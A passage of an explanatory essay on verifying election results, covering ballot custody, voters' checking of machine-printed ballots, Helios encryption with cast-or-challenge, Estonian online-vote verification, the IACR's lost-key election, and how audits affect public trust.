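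An observer also has to trust that nobody has tampered with the ballots. The audit's statistics can't detect this, so if someone swapped a box beforehand, the auditors would confirm the wrong result. Lindeman and Stark warn that an audit might be "mere theater" unless officials can show that nobody has altered, added or lost any ballots. Verified Voting (2020), an American group that promotes such audits, lists storage records, an unbroken chain of custody and public observation among the requirements. An observer can't guard a warehouse for three weeks, but she can ask who did, and she can recognise a broken seal. Rival parties can also post their own guards.

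### Whether voters look at their printed ballots

Paper ballots must also record what voters wanted. In parts of the United States, voters choose on a touch screen and a ballot-marking device prints the ballot. Appel, DeMillo and Stark (2020), in *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters*, point out that someone could hack the device so that it prints the wrong name. Only the voter could notice the error, because an audit would find that the count matched the printed ballots. The printed record that the German court suggested would also depend on voters to notice errors.

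In *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues tested in 2019 whether voters notice when a machine changes their ballot. They set up a mock polling place in two libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan, with real voting machines that they had altered to change one race on every printed ballot. The 241 participants didn't know that the study was about security. Among the 91 who received no special prompting, 40 per cent looked at the printout and 6.6 per cent told a poll worker that something was wrong.

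They worked out what this means for an election with a margin of 1 per cent and 1,000 voters at each polling place. An attacker would need to switch five votes at each one. If 80 per cent of voters spotted and corrected a wrong ballot, he would have to misprint 25 ballots to switch five, and each polling place would receive 20 complaints. If only 6.6 per cent did, by the same reasoning, only about one polling place in three would receive a complaint. Poll workers would probably assume that the voter had made a mistake, and she couldn't prove otherwise, because nobody saw what she pressed. Of the 44 participants who said they had noticed a change, five thought they might have caused it themselves.

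Reminders helped only at the right moment. A sign above the ballot scanner had no effect, and 11 of the 30 people who passed it didn't notice it. When poll workers spoke to voters after the ballot had printed, 14 per cent reported the error. Reporting was highest, at 18 of 21, among people who were given a list of candidates to vote for and then asked whether they had reviewed each selection. That group was very small, and real voters choose their own candidates, but they could bring a list of their choices.

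Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020), in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, found that most voters are able to check a printed ballot but usually don't. *Why voters should mark ballots by hand*, by Appel, reports similar behavior at a real polling place, where half of the voters didn't inspect their printouts and the others spent an average of 3.9 seconds on a ballot with 18 contests.

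One response is to test the devices instead of relying on voters. In *On the security of ballot marking devices*, Wallach (2019) thinks that reasonable auditing procedures could show officials that the devices work, so voters could keep the benefits of using them. Bernhard and colleagues doubt that testing can rule out this kind of attack, and think that marking ballots by hand is safest for now. Many people with disabilities can't mark ballots by hand, and other voters sometimes make mistakes that invalidate theirs. Offering the devices only to people who need or prefer them would limit how many votes an attacker could change, but the voters who most need the devices would be among those still exposed.

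### Encrypted votes that voters can test

Cryptographers have designed systems in which each voter can check that her own vote was recorded correctly and anyone can check the total, without anyone learning how others voted. They call this end-to-end verifiability. Helios, a free program for online elections, is one example.

The voter's computer records a 1 for each candidate she supports and a 0 for each one she doesn't, and encrypts each number. It uses two public numbers, *g* and *h*, and a secret number *r* that it picks at random each time. The encrypted form of a vote *v* is the pair

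(*g*^*r*, *g*^*v* × *h*^*r*),

where the computer keeps only the remainder after dividing by a very large prime. Because *r* is random, two votes for the same candidate look different. If someone multiplies two encrypted votes together, part by part, the result is

(*g*^(*r*₁+*r*₂), *g*^(*v*₁+*v*₂) × *h*^(*r*₁+*r*₂)),

which is an encryption of *v*₁ + *v*₂. Officials can therefore multiply all the encrypted votes and decrypt only the total. They also publish mathematical proofs that every vote was a 0 or a 1 and that they decrypted the total correctly, and anyone can test these with software.

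The voter keeps a receipt, a short code calculated from her encrypted vote. The organisers publish a list of all the codes, and if hers is missing she knows something went wrong. She can't use the code to prove how she voted, so nobody can buy her vote or punish her for it.

But a dishonest computer could have encrypted a vote for somebody else, and the code would look just as random. In 2006 the cryptographer Josh Benaloh proposed a remedy, now usually called cast-or-challenge. The computer first shows the code, which commits it to one encrypted vote. The voter then decides whether to cast the vote or challenge it. If she challenges it, the computer must reveal *r*, and she can use another device to repeat the encryption and check whether her choice produces the same code. Her challenged vote doesn't count, because *r* would prove how she had voted, so she starts again.

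The computer has to cheat before it knows which votes the voters will challenge. If 1 per cent of votes face a challenge at random, each altered vote has a 99 per cent chance of escaping, and the chance that 500 all escape is

0.99^500 ≈ 0.7 per cent.

The same reasoning is behind the 311 ballots, and challenges likewise protect people who never check anything. This protection depends on challengers finishing the test and reporting what they find. If only half of them do, the chance that all 500 go undetected rises to 8 per cent. If instead only one vote in a thousand is challenged, the chance is 61 per cent.

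A voter who challenges also has an advantage over one who finds a misprinted ballot, because her challenged vote won't count and she can therefore make her choices in front of a witness. The calculation fails, however, if the software can guess who will challenge, since it might then cheat only people who hurry through the screens.

Estonia lets online voters check their votes, though not by cast-or-challenge. A voter can scan a code with an app on a second device to see the vote that the server received. In the 2025 local elections, 270,818 of 594,117 voters voted online, according to Valimised.ee (2025), the official election site. RIA's *I-voting*, from the state agency responsible for information systems, reports that nearly 10 per cent of online voters used the app in the 2024 European election, a record. If these users were a random tenth of online voters and would all report an error,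 the chance of 50 altered votes all going undetected would be about 0.5 per cent. But people who use the app are probably more comfortable with technology, so altered votes among other voters would be less likely to come to light. The app also doesn't test whether officials counted the vote correctly.

Such systems would probably not satisfy the German court. A voter can compare two codes without training, but she needs a cryptographer to explain why a match means anything. The judges left open whether methods other than a separate record might be acceptable.

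### The cryptographers' lost key

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) uses Helios to elect its officers. Its 2025 vote was scheduled to end on 14 November (IACR, 2025). Three trustees each held part of the key needed to decrypt the total. Schneier, in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, quotes the association's explanation that it required all three parts so that no two trustees could collude to read individual votes. One trustee permanently lost his part, so nobody could find out who had won, and the association had to rerun the election.

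CyberMaterial's *Cryptographers void election after key loss* reports that any two of the three parts of the key will be enough in future. If each trustee has, say, a 2 per cent chance of losing their part, the old rule, which required all three, fails about 6 per cent of the time and the new one about 0.1 per cent. But under the new rule, two dishonest trustees could read people's votes.

The members lost some time, but nobody deceived them. heise online's *WTF* notes that the election's public page showed whose key was missing. For a layperson, this failure is much better than a machine quietly producing the wrong total, though it happened in an election that a highly expert electorate had arranged. With paper ballots, somebody could still have counted the votes after the mistake.

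### Whether audits reassure voters

Lindeman and Stark expect that simple calculations can increase public confidence, because anyone interested can check them. Experiments suggest that the effect depends on what people hear. In a 2021 study by Asmita Dalela, Oksana Kulyk and Carsten Schürmann, 105 US residents felt less confident when they learned how many ballots a risk-limiting audit had examined. A sample of 311 ballots out of several million sounds careless to someone who doesn't know why it is enough. An official who wants people's confidence to match the evidence could explain the argument about one misread ballot in a hundred before giving the sample size.

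In *Trust in the Count*, Jacob Jaffe and colleagues (2024) described audits to 2,000 Americans and found that how an audit was run, including who conducted it, mattered more to respondents than its findings. This is partly sensible, since a favourable finding from a partisan auditor is worth little. But someone who ignores the findings learns only that an audit took place.

Both experiments used descriptions of audits, so they can't show how people react when their own candidate has just lost. These are the people an audit most needs to reach, and the record from real elections is discouraging. In November 2020, Georgia counted about five million presidential ballots by hand and confirmed that Joe Biden had won the state, but polls over the following months found that most Republicans nationally didn't think he had been legitimately elected. Some of them might have doubted the result even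 more without the count, and many outside Georgia may never have heard of it.

An audit can still give the losing side's supporters a reason to accept the result that doesn't depend on trusting officials. Their candidate's observers hope to find a mistake, as the residents' engineer did. If those observers helped to roll the dice, examined the ballots and reported nothing wrong, that is strong evidence for the people who trust them. This evidence is lost if the candidate disowns his observers or tells his supporters beforehand that the audit is a sham. Lindeman and Stark note that auditors can add ballots chosen by other means to the random sample, so officials could also let the losing candidate name the boxes he finds most suspicious and open those.
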